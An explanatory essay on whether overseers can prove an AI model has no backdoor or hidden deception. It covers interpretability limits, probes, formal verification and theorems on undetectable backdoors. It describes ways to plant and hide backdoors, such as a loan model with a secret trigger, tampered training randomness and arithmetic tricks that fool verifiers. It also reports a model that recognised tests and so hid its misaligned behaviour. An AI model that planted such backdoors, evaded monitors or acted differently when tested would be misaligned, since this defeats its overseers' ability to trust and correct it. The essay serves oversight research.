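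The measure of what the explanation leaves out has the same weakness. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites Goodfire's finding that deleting the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, averaged over a lot of text. Suppose the average loss is 2 units, and removing a backdoor would change the loss by 10 units on one token in a million. The average would then change by 0.0005%. The 2.9% that Goodfire could not account for is nearly 6,000 times larger, so the average can't show that it is harmless, though it may well be.

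Other researchers doubt that the understanding goes so deep. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to explain networks mathematically, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Different standards probably explain part of the gap between "most neurons" and 0.01%. It is much easier to predict when a neuron will fire than to explain exactly what the network does with the result.

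### The last 0.1%

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability was the only realistic way to make sure an AI system was not deceiving people. In 2025 he argued against that view, partly because it is hard to prove a negative. A researcher who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed it, and no particular level of understanding removes the doubt. Even if 99.9% of the model is understood, the deception could be in the remaining 0.1%.

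How much room that leaves depends on what the percentage measures. Researchers usually report the share of variance explained, which is based on squared distances. The relative length of the unexplained part is the square root of its share, so it is larger than the percentage suggests.

| Share of variance explained | Size of the remainder, as a share of the activation's typical length |
|---|---|
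| 60% | 63% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 3.2% |
| 99.99% | 1% |

In an activation of 4,000 numbers, a typical number is about 1.6% of the vector's length. Even at 99.9% explained variance, the remainder could carry a signal twice as strong as a typical number, and a backdoor needs only enough signal to distinguish "trigger present" from "trigger absent". These figures are also averages over ordinary text, and the remainder could be much larger on the trigger itself.

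The remainder is harmless if the later layers don't use it. Engels and colleagues tested this by replacing the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model's predictions got worse, and each part of the error made them worse roughly in proportion to its size. So the remainder influences what the model writes, at least a little.

An overseer could try to put an upper bound on that influence. If no change to an activation can alter the output by more than *K* times the size of the change, then a remainder of size *r* can alter it by at most *Kr*. But if each layer can at worst double a disturbance, 20 layers can multiply it about a million times, so the bound is valid but too loose to be useful. Measuring the effect of typical disturbances gives a far smaller number, but an attacker would choose an atypical disturbance. Proofs built from explanations of the network's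 mechanism are an attempt to find a tighter bound that is still valid.

A more direct answer, proposed in one reply to Nanda, is to delete the part of the model that isn't understood. Anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could run just that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. This would work if that part really were understood, and the only loss would be in performance. The rest would have to be deleted at every layer, because a later layer could otherwise recompute the missing signal from what was left.

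Nanda accepted the reply in principle but doubted that today's explanations qualify. An autoencoder's output includes the exact strength of each active feature, and those values could carry hidden information. A feature may also mean something slightly different from its label. A critic in the same discussion added that existing explanations cover about 20% to 50% of the very small parts of models they address. For now, deleting everything unexplained would leave a model that performs poorly and has no guarantee.

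### Turning activity into text

Newer tools describe an activation in plain words instead of listing its features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the second is trained to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The text scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original, so the descriptions carry more information as training continues. The finished tools explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

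The descriptions are good at suggesting what to investigate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the team to faulty training data that paired English prompts with replies in other languages. In another test, the team edited a description of a half-finished rhyme so that "rabbit" became "mouse", turned both versions back into activations, and pushed the model along the difference between them. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time, so the descriptions capture something that affects the output.

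But the descriptions also include made-up details. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, the tool may name a king the passage never mentions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such a tool can hallucinate the thoughts an overseer wants to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deal with this by looking for claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens, which are more often true, and by checking them with other methods.

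Those precautions reduce false alarms, but a claim that something is absent depends on how often the tool misses it. The training score rewards text that accounts for most of an activation, so the text can omit a small but important component with little effect on the score. Researchers also can't check for omissions directly, because they can't observe what a model "really" believes. To find out whether the tool could detect a model's suspicion that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the tool's descriptions across situations. The suspicion appeared more often in descriptions of test transcripts than of real traffic, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the tool sometimes detects the suspicion, but it doesn't establish the tool's detection power, which an overseer would need to know to interpret a description that doesn't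 mention suspicion.

Cleaning up the output can make this worse. The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool, lists words for the concepts a model holds at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it partly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings and filtering out spurious words. The new version shows the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, but an auditor relying on a word's absence would still have to check that the filter had not removed it.

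### Two narrower methods

A probe checks for one particular state instead of trying to describe everything. To build one, a researcher collects activations from examples where the state is present, such as the model knowingly writing a falsehood, and from others where it is absent. The researcher then fits a simple formula to tell the two groups apart. The formula multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the activation if the total passes a threshold. This takes so little compute that a developer can run the probe on every reply.

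Testing a probe on examples not used to train it measures its detection rate and false-alarm rate. The probe can therefore support a claim about a bounded period, for example that no reply last month set it off and that it catches 95% of known cases. False alarms are a practical difficulty because, at a rate of 0.1%, ten million replies would produce 10,000 of them, and somebody would have to investigate each one before anyone could make the claim.

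The 95% applies only to cases like the examples. Nanda and his colleagues warn that a lie detector that has learned to catch a model explicitly thinking it should lie would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but fail on subtler deception. A probe also reads only current activity, so a probe for sabotage has nothing to detect until someone uses the trigger. A negative result during testing is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do later.

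The second method estimates how often a model would produce an output, even one too rare to find by random sampling. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two ways of doing this in small language models, using outputs that appeared on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs.

One way, activation extrapolation, fits a curve to the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and uses the curve's tail to estimate how often a rare output would occur. Suppose a model prints a certain word only when that word's score is the highest, and that on random inputs it falls short of the highest other score by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the shortfalls follow a normal curve, the model prints the word only when the shortfall is at least five standard deviations below its average, which happens about once in 3.5 million inputs. The auditor can calculate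 this without seeing the model print the word.

The other method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the output likely and then corrects for the bias this introduces. It was the more accurate of the two, and both beat plain random sampling. That ranking is discouraging for backdoors, because a well-made trigger leaves the search nothing to follow. Extrapolation doesn't need to find the trigger, but it assumes that the tail continues the curve seen in ordinary inputs. A backdoor would make a separate bump far from the rest, and ordinary inputs would give no evidence of it. The bump would also be hard to distinguish from zero, since a particular ten-token trigger turns up in about one random sequence in 10^47.

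Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have since tried to calculate such probabilities from the model's weights, aiming to match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computing. This kind of estimate could in principle detect a bump in the model's behavior that random sampling had missed. An overseer who wants a residual bound would still need to know how far wrong the estimate could be.

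### Why two laboratories changed course

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that over the previous year it had moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had reduced their error, but could not tell how much the reduction mattered: "And what does lower but still non-zero error mean?" It learned more from practical tasks. The team had expected probes built from autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders did help find things nobody had thought to look for, including a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model for an auditing exercise.

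The post's leading example is a negative claim that turned out to be false. Anthropic measured a rate of 0% when it ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers found the direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition, subtracted it, and ran the tests again. The rate rose to about 8%. Subtracting one well-chosen direction was enough to show that the 0% result could not be trusted. The same technique could not have confirmed that misaligned behaviour was absent, because it only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

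Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so overseers who read only the written reasoning will miss more. Another reason is that investigators of several real incidents, including cyber exploits against real systems, needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic now runs some monitors in production that are based on tools for turning a model's activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

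Both teams see some use in an overseer examining the inside of a model. Nanda advises treating interpretability as one imperfect check among several, valuable because it tends to fail in different cases from the others. Repeating the scan that was blind to a fifth of backdoors could not bring the chance of a backdoor below about 2.2%. Adding an internal method that caught half of the backdoors the scan misses would lower that limit to 1.1%. To show that the method catches half, the auditor would have to plant backdoors of kinds the scan misses and count how many the method finds.

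## The view that absence should be proved

Testing a model and inspecting its internals both leave some chance of missing something that is there. Supporters of formal verification try to remove that chance by specifying exactly what must never happen and proving mathematically that it cannot. The proof covers every input in its domain, including those no tester would think to try. If the proof is correct and applies to the system that actually runs, its detection power is 100% for anything that violates the specification.

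An engineer can try to prove something about a neural network or about the ordinary programs that AI systems write and use. Proofs about programs are much more advanced, but the basic difficulty is easier to see in a small network.

### A network with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden neurons, and its output is their sum:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5)

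*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

output = *h*₁ + *h*₂

ReLU is a common function in neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. Suppose an overseer needs to know that the output of a network using ReLU never goes above 1.2. A tester could try 3,000 random inputs and see no violation, but by the rule of three that only shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.1% of inputs cause one.

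The kind of proof that needs the least computation works out a range for each neuron in turn. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5 can't exceed 0.5, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.5. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ can't exceed 1, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most 1.5. This limit is valid but too high to settle the overseer's question, because *h*₁ reaches 0.5 only when both inputs are 1, while *h*₂ reaches 1 only when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0.

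Keeping the inputs in the formulas helps. Over any range, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints. That gives *h*₁ ≤ 0.25(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and *h*₂ ≤ 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1). Adding the two gives 0.75*x*₁ − 0.25*x*₂ + 0.5, which is at most 1.25. This bound is closer, but still not below 1.2.

The proof has two cases. If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is 1.5 or less, then *h*₁ is zero and the output is *h*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is more than 1.5, both inputs must be above 0.5, since neither can exceed 1. They then differ by less than 0.5, so *h*₂ is below 0.5. Since *h*₁ is at most 0.5, the output is below 1. The maximum output is therefore 1, when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, so the claim "never above 1.2" holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

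Verification researchers call a method sound if every property it verifies is true, and complete if it can verify every true property. Working out ranges is sound but incomplete, so its failure to prove a claim is not evidence against the claim. Splitting into cases is both, as long as it is feasible to check every case.

### From two neurons to millions

Each neuron that might be either on or off doubles the number of cases. A program that checked a million cases a second would soon fall behind:

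| Neurons that could be on or off | Cases | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a thousandth of a second |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 36 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^16 years |

Modern verifiers avoid most of this work with a method called branch and bound. The verifier first computes limits that take little computation, like the one that gave 1.25. If they are too loose to settle the claim, it splits on one neuron, recomputes the limits for each half, and drops any half where the claim now holds. It splits further only where the claim is still undecided. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that graphics processors can do some or all of this, which makes it much faster. Other verifiers turn the whole question into equations and inequalities and pass them to a general-purpose solver.

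An annual competition tests these programs on problems that roughly show what they can handle. In 2022 the problems included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but some of the problems on that network allowed only a single pixel to change. When the inputs can vary only slightly, most neurons stay on or stay off throughout, and few need splitting. A claim about every possible prompt does not limit the inputs in this way, and the largest language models have thousands of times as many weights as VGG-16. In 2026, a proof that covers all the behaviour of such a model is still far beyond these methods.

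### Proving that no trigger of a given shape works

Verifiers usually prove that small changes to one particular image don't alter its label. Such proofs are little use against a backdoor, because its trigger can be a large change and works on many images. In 2022 Pham and Sun published a way to prove something closer to what an overseer wants. They considered networks that read handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. The trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel stamp that makes the network give a label the attacker chose, such as "0", on at least 90% of images.

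The procedure draws five images at random and picks a position for the stamp. In each image, it lets the nine stamped pixels take any value and keeps the others fixed. It then computes limits on the network's outputs, much as in the two-neuron example. If "0" can't get the highest score on one of the five images, whatever the nine pixels are, then no stamp in that position works on all five. The procedure repeats this for each position. With 256 shades per pixel, there are about 5 × 10^21 possible stamps, and the calculation covers all of them without testing any individually.

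The rest of the argument is statistical. A stamp that works on 90% of images would work on all five images in a random set about 59% of the time (0.9^5). A network with such a backdoor would pass a round at most 41% of the time, and would pass four rounds in a row less than 3% of the time. Pham and Sun used a more cautious test, which took between 95 and 188 rounds on one network, depending on the label. They sampled the images but used proof for the stamps, because a random search for a working stamp would be hopeless.

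In a larger trial, the researchers tried to rule out a stamp that worked on all of 100 fixed images, for each of ten labels on 51 networks. They succeeded in 455 of the 510 cases. Most of the networks had at most 50 neurons per layer, and the running times ranged from 14 seconds to several hours.

Pham and Sun also found stamps with a success rate of 80% for two labels on a network that nobody had tampered with. A network can acquire a trigger by accident, so a proof about triggers does not establish what anyone intended. Their result also does not cover secret phrases in a language model or triggers that change with the image.

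### How hard these questions are

Better engineering will speed verifiers up, but only within limits. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) works out how hard several security questions are in the worst case for networks built from ReLU neurons.

Non-interference is the requirement that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. For example, a bank might want to know that a credit model's score never depends on the applicant's religion. Two applicants who differ only in religion and get different scores are enough to show quickly that it does. But when the score never depends on religion, no known kind of proof is always short. Wurm proved that non-interference is co-NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable evidence. Every known method for solving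 co-NP-complete problems takes exponentially long in the worst case.

Detecting triggers is harder still. Wurm considered triggers built from a finite set of values, such as the pixel values in a digital image. Even if an informer hands the overseer the trigger, checking that it works on every input is a co-NP-complete problem. Finding the trigger, or showing that there isn't one, adds another layer of search, and Wurm proved that this puts the question one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. A scanner therefore can't settle every case with a manageable number of calls to an ordinary verifier unless the hierarchy collapses, which most theorists think unlikely.

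Many scanners look for triggers by adjusting pixel values smoothly, as if any number were allowed. Wurm constructed a clean network that appears to have a backdoor when scanned this way, because a pixel value of one half has an effect that neither 0 nor 1 can have. This might explain why such scanners often "reconstruct" triggers that nobody planted.

These results are about the worst case, and a particular network may be easy to verify, as many of Pham and Sun's were. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, but that result is about networks deliberately built in one particular way.

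Wurm also argues that exact non-interference is the wrong requirement for a trained network. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will almost certainly depend on it slightly, though usually far too little to matter. A bank would be satisfied to know that religion never changes the score *appreciably*. Wurm places that question a level higher too, so the version people want is harder than the one verifiers can already handle.

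### Shorter proofs from explanations

An explanation of how a network works could make a proof about it much shorter. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea on tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, which they had trained to pick out the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The longest proof consists of running the network on all of them and counting the right answers.

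A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism, which is to give more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most attention. The proof can check the attention and the copying separately, which takes on the order of 64^3 steps, or about 262,000, instead of 64^4. The difference is much greater for longer lists, because running the network on every input takes 64 times as much work for each extra number.

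The team wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy than the network actually had, although a more faithful explanation of the mechanism raised the guarantee. The main obstacle was the part of each calculation that the explanation left out. A proof has to assume the worst-case error from each omitted piece, and these errors add up in the proof even when they mostly cancel in practice. The part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained would pose the same problem on a far larger scale.

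An overseer looking for a backdoor also needs more than a guarantee of accuracy. A proof that the network is right on 99% of the 16.8 million inputs still allows about 168,000 mistakes, any one of which could be a backdoor's trigger. The team's approach could in principle support a limit that holds on every input, but the proof would then have to show that the leftovers can't change the answer on any input, which is much stricter than showing that they seldom do.

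### Programs that AI systems write

When an AI system writes a program, the overseer may not need to understand the system. The program is a separate object with an exact meaning, and a proof about it holds no matter who or what wrote it.

Consider the claim that a program has no side effects. A tester could copy the computer's memory before each run and compare it afterwards, but this covers only the runs that somebody tried. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, offers a more economical way to establish the claim. Its basic statement has the form {*P*} *C* {*Q*}. This means that if *P* describes the memory beforehand, the program *C* runs without a memory error, and *Q* describes the memory if it finishes. The expression *P* ∗ *R* means that the memory divides into two separate parts, one described by *P* and the other by *R*. The frame rule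 then allows this step:

from {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, conclude {*P* ∗ *R*} *C* {*Q* ∗ *R*}

Here *R* can be any description of the rest of the memory, as long as *C* doesn't change a variable that *R* mentions. Suppose someone has proved that a program changes cell 10 from 5 to 0, using a *P* that mentions only cell 10. If the computer has a million other cells, they all keep their contents, and the proof doesn't have to list them. The step is valid because touching a cell outside *P* counts as an error, so the original proof has already shown that the program doesn't touch one.

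The same reasoning could support the claim that an agent's script left a colleague's files alone. An engineer would describe each file as a separate resource and prove that the script needs only the files in its own project. But the frame rule covers only the resources in the description, so if the description leaves out the network, the script might still send an email.

An information-flow proof shows that secret data does not influence public outputs, a property called non-interference. The engineer labels some data secret and some outputs public, then proves that any two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets give the same public outputs. This also rules out indirect influence. For example, a program that prints "1" when a secret bit is 1 and "0" otherwise reveals the bit without copying it. Exact non-interference is much more realistic for a program than for a trained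 network, because a programmer can write code that never reads the secret.

On the server that holds the weights, for example, an engineer could prove that the output of a program that reports the room temperature every hour does not depend on the weights. This proof is impossible for the program that answers customers, because its replies depend on the weights by design. The engineer could instead prove that nothing except the replies depends on the weights. That would narrow an investigation considerably, though a thief might still hide data in the replies.

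### Letting an untrusted author supply the proof

Checking a proof is routine even when finding it is very hard. George Necula and Peter Lee used this difference in 1996, in a scheme called proof-carrying code. The party that will run the program publishes its safety rules, and the program's author sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rules. The recipient's computer works out from the program what statement needs proving, and a small checker goes through the proof line by line. If any step fails, the recipient rejects the program. The scheme works even if the author is careless or hostile, because the recipient relies only on the rules, the checker and the software that works out the statement.

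Proving absence suits AI systems well. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a language model "hallucinates" while writing a proof, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker itself is a small amount of code that people have verified.

An overseer could use the scheme without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. If a coding model must prove that each program it writes has no security hole, a backdoored model can't supply a valid proof for a program with a hole, whatever triggered the backdoor. The overseer only has to check a claim about each finished program, rather than one about everything the model might do.

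Until recently this took too much work for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) for the language C. Verifying CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines.

### Proofs on a larger scale

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, reported a large drop in that cost. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests software by fuzzing, or feeding it unusual inputs and watching for crashes.

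Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to a function in a library. The team converted these tests, which check for crashes only on the inputs somebody tried, into specifications requiring that the program never crash on any input below a size limit. Claude then wrote proofs for Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

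The number of different inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover a noticeable share of them. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, more than 4,000 times the length of CompCert's verification. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a binary of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 per instruction. Nobody will read proofs this long, but that doesn't matter if the checker is reliable.

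The attempt to prove the libraries safe also uncovered bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds that fuzzing had missed, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and let certain inputs overflow a buffer. Fuzzing was therefore worse at detecting bugs in these libraries than its long record of clean runs might have suggested.

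The proofs concern compiled code, which is what a computer runs. An engineer who verifies only the source code still has to trust the compiler. A week after Anthropic's report, Leip (2026) announced a proof about the complete run of a Linux program on x86 in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. The x86 processor family is much more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model. Leip, whose employer Zellic sells security reviews, believes it is the first published proof of its kind. He says a main reason for working on compiled code is that people have to take less code and documentation on trust.

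### When the running system differs from the verified one

A proof about a neural network usually treats its weights and activations as exact real numbers. Computers round these numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. In the common double-precision format, a computer working from left to right calculates 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 as 0, because the format can't represent 2^53 + 1 exactly. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets the correct answer, 1. Large AI systems split each sum among many processors, and the order can vary from run to run.

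An attacker can exploit the difference between exact arithmetic and a machine's arithmetic. Suppose part of a network computes a harmful signal *s* between 0 and 10, and another part computes *t* = 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. The next neuron computes ReLU(*s* − 10*t*). In exact arithmetic *t* is 1, so the neuron always outputs zero and a verifier can correctly prove that the harmful signal never gets through. On a machine that computes *t* as 0, the whole signal gets through. The machine's arithmetic triggers this backdoor, so the input doesn't need to contain a trigger.

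Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave a guarantee that the running network could break. They stress that more precise verification wouldn't help, because the verifier's answer was already correct for the exact network, which is a different mathematical object from the running one.

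The objection is serious for anyone who relies on such proofs against a hostile developer, but it has partial remedies. If the operator fixes the precision and order of every operation, a verifier can calculate limits for that exact sequence. Another option, mentioned by Szász and colleagues, is fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known maximum. Both remedies would restrict how operators run their models and may slow the models down.

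The weights in memory can also differ from the ones in the file, for example if radiation or an attacker flips a bit. Wurm showed that allowing for uncertain weights makes verification fundamentally harder, because the unknown weights multiply the unknown activations. Even for networks simple enough to verify easily when the weights are known, the problem becomes at least as hard as solving general systems of polynomial equations. Narrowing the range of possible errors doesn't help. Operators mostly rely on error-correcting memory instead.

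Proofs about compiled programs leave a smaller gap between what is proved and what the machine does, because they cover the machine's instructions one by one. They still depend on a model of the processor, and a proof does not apply to a chip that behaves differently from that model.

### What the specification leaves out

A proof can also be correct and about the right system but not cover what the overseer cares about. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

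Negative claims are especially prone to this, because something can go wrong in so many ways. A program that has been proved never to write to a file may still get another program to write to it. A program may also keep a secret out of every message it sends but take slightly longer to run when the secret bit is 1. It will pass if the specification doesn't count running time as something an outsider can observe. Wurm's definition of a trigger has a similar gap. It requires the trigger to work on every permitted input, so it excludes a trigger that fails on one input in a million, even though that trigger would still be very useful to an attacker.

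The Anthropic proofs rule out crashes and memory errors, which many serious attacks exploit. A library that accepted a secret password would still pass as long as it never crashed. The specifications came from existing tests, so Claude could not choose an easy theorem. In a few cases the team could also prove stronger properties. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to its published standard. Most software has no standard that precise, and nobody has one for how a general-purpose language model should behave.

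Companies sometimes describe a system as verified when they have verified only part of it. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced the formal verification of the core chips (software components) of SP1 Hypercube, which produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) applies this technique to language models. SP1 Hypercube still turned out to have a bug. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) reviewed what had been proved and concluded that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

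As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the human effort goes into the statement to be proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits, which led to 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but say that such a run doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but Succinct had the same experience. Its *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing the proofs. People had to compare each line with the original paper, and they spent most of their time rewriting Claude's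 definitions until they were easy to read.

That review matters even more if the AI system is under suspicion. A dishonest system that can't get a false proof past the checker can still propose a weaker theorem, and the checker will accept a valid proof of it. An overseer can leave 600,000 lines of proof to the checker, but has to read the page that states the theorem, and preferably should have written it.

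## The view that inspection cannot rule out a hidden backdoor

A developer who wants to show that a network has no backdoor can choose one that is easy to verify, but a dishonest developer can deliberately choose one that is hard to verify. Cryptographers have proved that, for some networks, an inspector who can see every weight does hardly better than guessing whether there is a backdoor. Sceptics conclude that a clean inspection of a model from an untrusted source is very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Nobody seriously disputes the theorems, but it is unclear how many models they cover.

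### Two meanings of undetectable

An honest company that sells safes with 20-digit codes might set one random code for each safe, tell the buyer, and keep no record, while a dishonest company would also add a second, secret code. An inspector could find the second code by trying every possibility, but at one code a second that would take about three trillion years. Cryptographers call this computational undetectability, meaning that the tampered object differs from the untampered one but no efficient method can find the difference. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

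Now suppose the dishonest company makes the same safes as the honest one, each with a single random code, but writes down each code before shipping. An inspector with unlimited time could find a safe's code but could not tell whether anyone had kept a copy, because the safes themselves are the same. This is statistical undetectability, or close to it. The honest and dishonest processes produce any given object with almost the same probability, so no amount of computing power helps an inspector tell which one was used.

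### The loan model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, gets it approved. The company then charges applicants to make this change. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate, because the secret change almost never appears in them by chance.

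The paper proves two main results, one of which concerns black-box testing. It assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, the company can backdoor any model so that no efficient tester will find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. A tester who reads the weights can't find such an input either, but might notice the mechanism that reacts to it.

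The other result also hides the backdoor's mechanism, but only in a narrow class of networks. These have one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are random numbers that training never changes. No efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network of this kind from one without a backdoor, even if the tester has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain well-studied problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Newer encryption standards rely on the same assumption. If a scan of such a network finds no backdoor, the bank therefore has practically no evidence that the network is free of one.

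The company plants the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. It uses the right data and the right algorithm, so a bank that audited everything except the random numbers would miss the backdoor. The bank would also have to make sure that the numbers were really random, for example by supplying them itself.

Practical networks usually start from random weights and then train all of them, and the theorem does not show that the backdoor would survive that training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. Another weakness for the attacker is that anyone who sees one doctored application can work out how to doctor others.

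### When unlimited computing power would not help

The 2022 result left open whether a much more powerful inspector could detect a backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proved that even such an inspector could not do so for one class of deep networks.

The paper measures the difference between honest and backdoored networks by total variation distance, the largest gap any test can achieve between its chance of flagging a backdoored network and its chance of flagging an honest one. If the first layer turns *n* input numbers into *m* numbers, the distance is at most about √(*m*/*n*), leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. For a network that compresses a million input numbers to 100, that is 1%. A test that flags 5% of honest networks could then flag at most 6% of backdoored ones. An overseer who initially thought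 there was a 10% chance of a backdoor would still think there was a 9.9% chance after a clean result.

The backdoor is a secret pattern that its owner can add to any input, changing the input a good deal but leaving the network's output almost the same. Networks of this class that nobody has tampered with also have such patterns, so an exhaustive search would find one in either kind of network and would not show whether anyone had planted it. The claim that the backdoor is undetectable doesn't depend on a cryptographic assumption. The proof uses one only to show that nobody else can efficiently find a pattern that works nearly as well.

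The theorem has four limits:

- The first layer must consist of random numbers from a normal distribution, and training must leave them alone.
- The later layers must not magnify small differences too much or shrink large ones too much. This excludes most ordinary classifiers, which end by squeezing many numbers into a few scores.
- The inputs must be whole numbers in a fixed range. Digital images and text already meet this condition.
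- The backdoor only makes different inputs look alike. It doesn't let the owner choose the output, so it would not be enough to get a loan approved or to make a coding model insert a security hole.

The team demonstrated the idea on small pictures of clothing. A network produced almost identical representations of an ankle boot with and without the planted pattern, and these were much more alike than its representations of two different ankle boots. In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted pattern worked very roughly a billion times better than anything the team's search algorithms found. But the theorem doesn't cover a backdoor that strong, and an inspector with unlimited computing power could in principle detect it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could, but they haven't proved it.

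### What is known about language models

No comparable theorem covers a large language model trained in the usual way. The nearest result, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024), relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was the original. As Bogdanov and colleagues point out, even the honest models in this result must contain scrambled circuits, and the method is far too slow for practical use. A buyer who found a scrambled circuit in a commercial language model would have good reason to investigate it.

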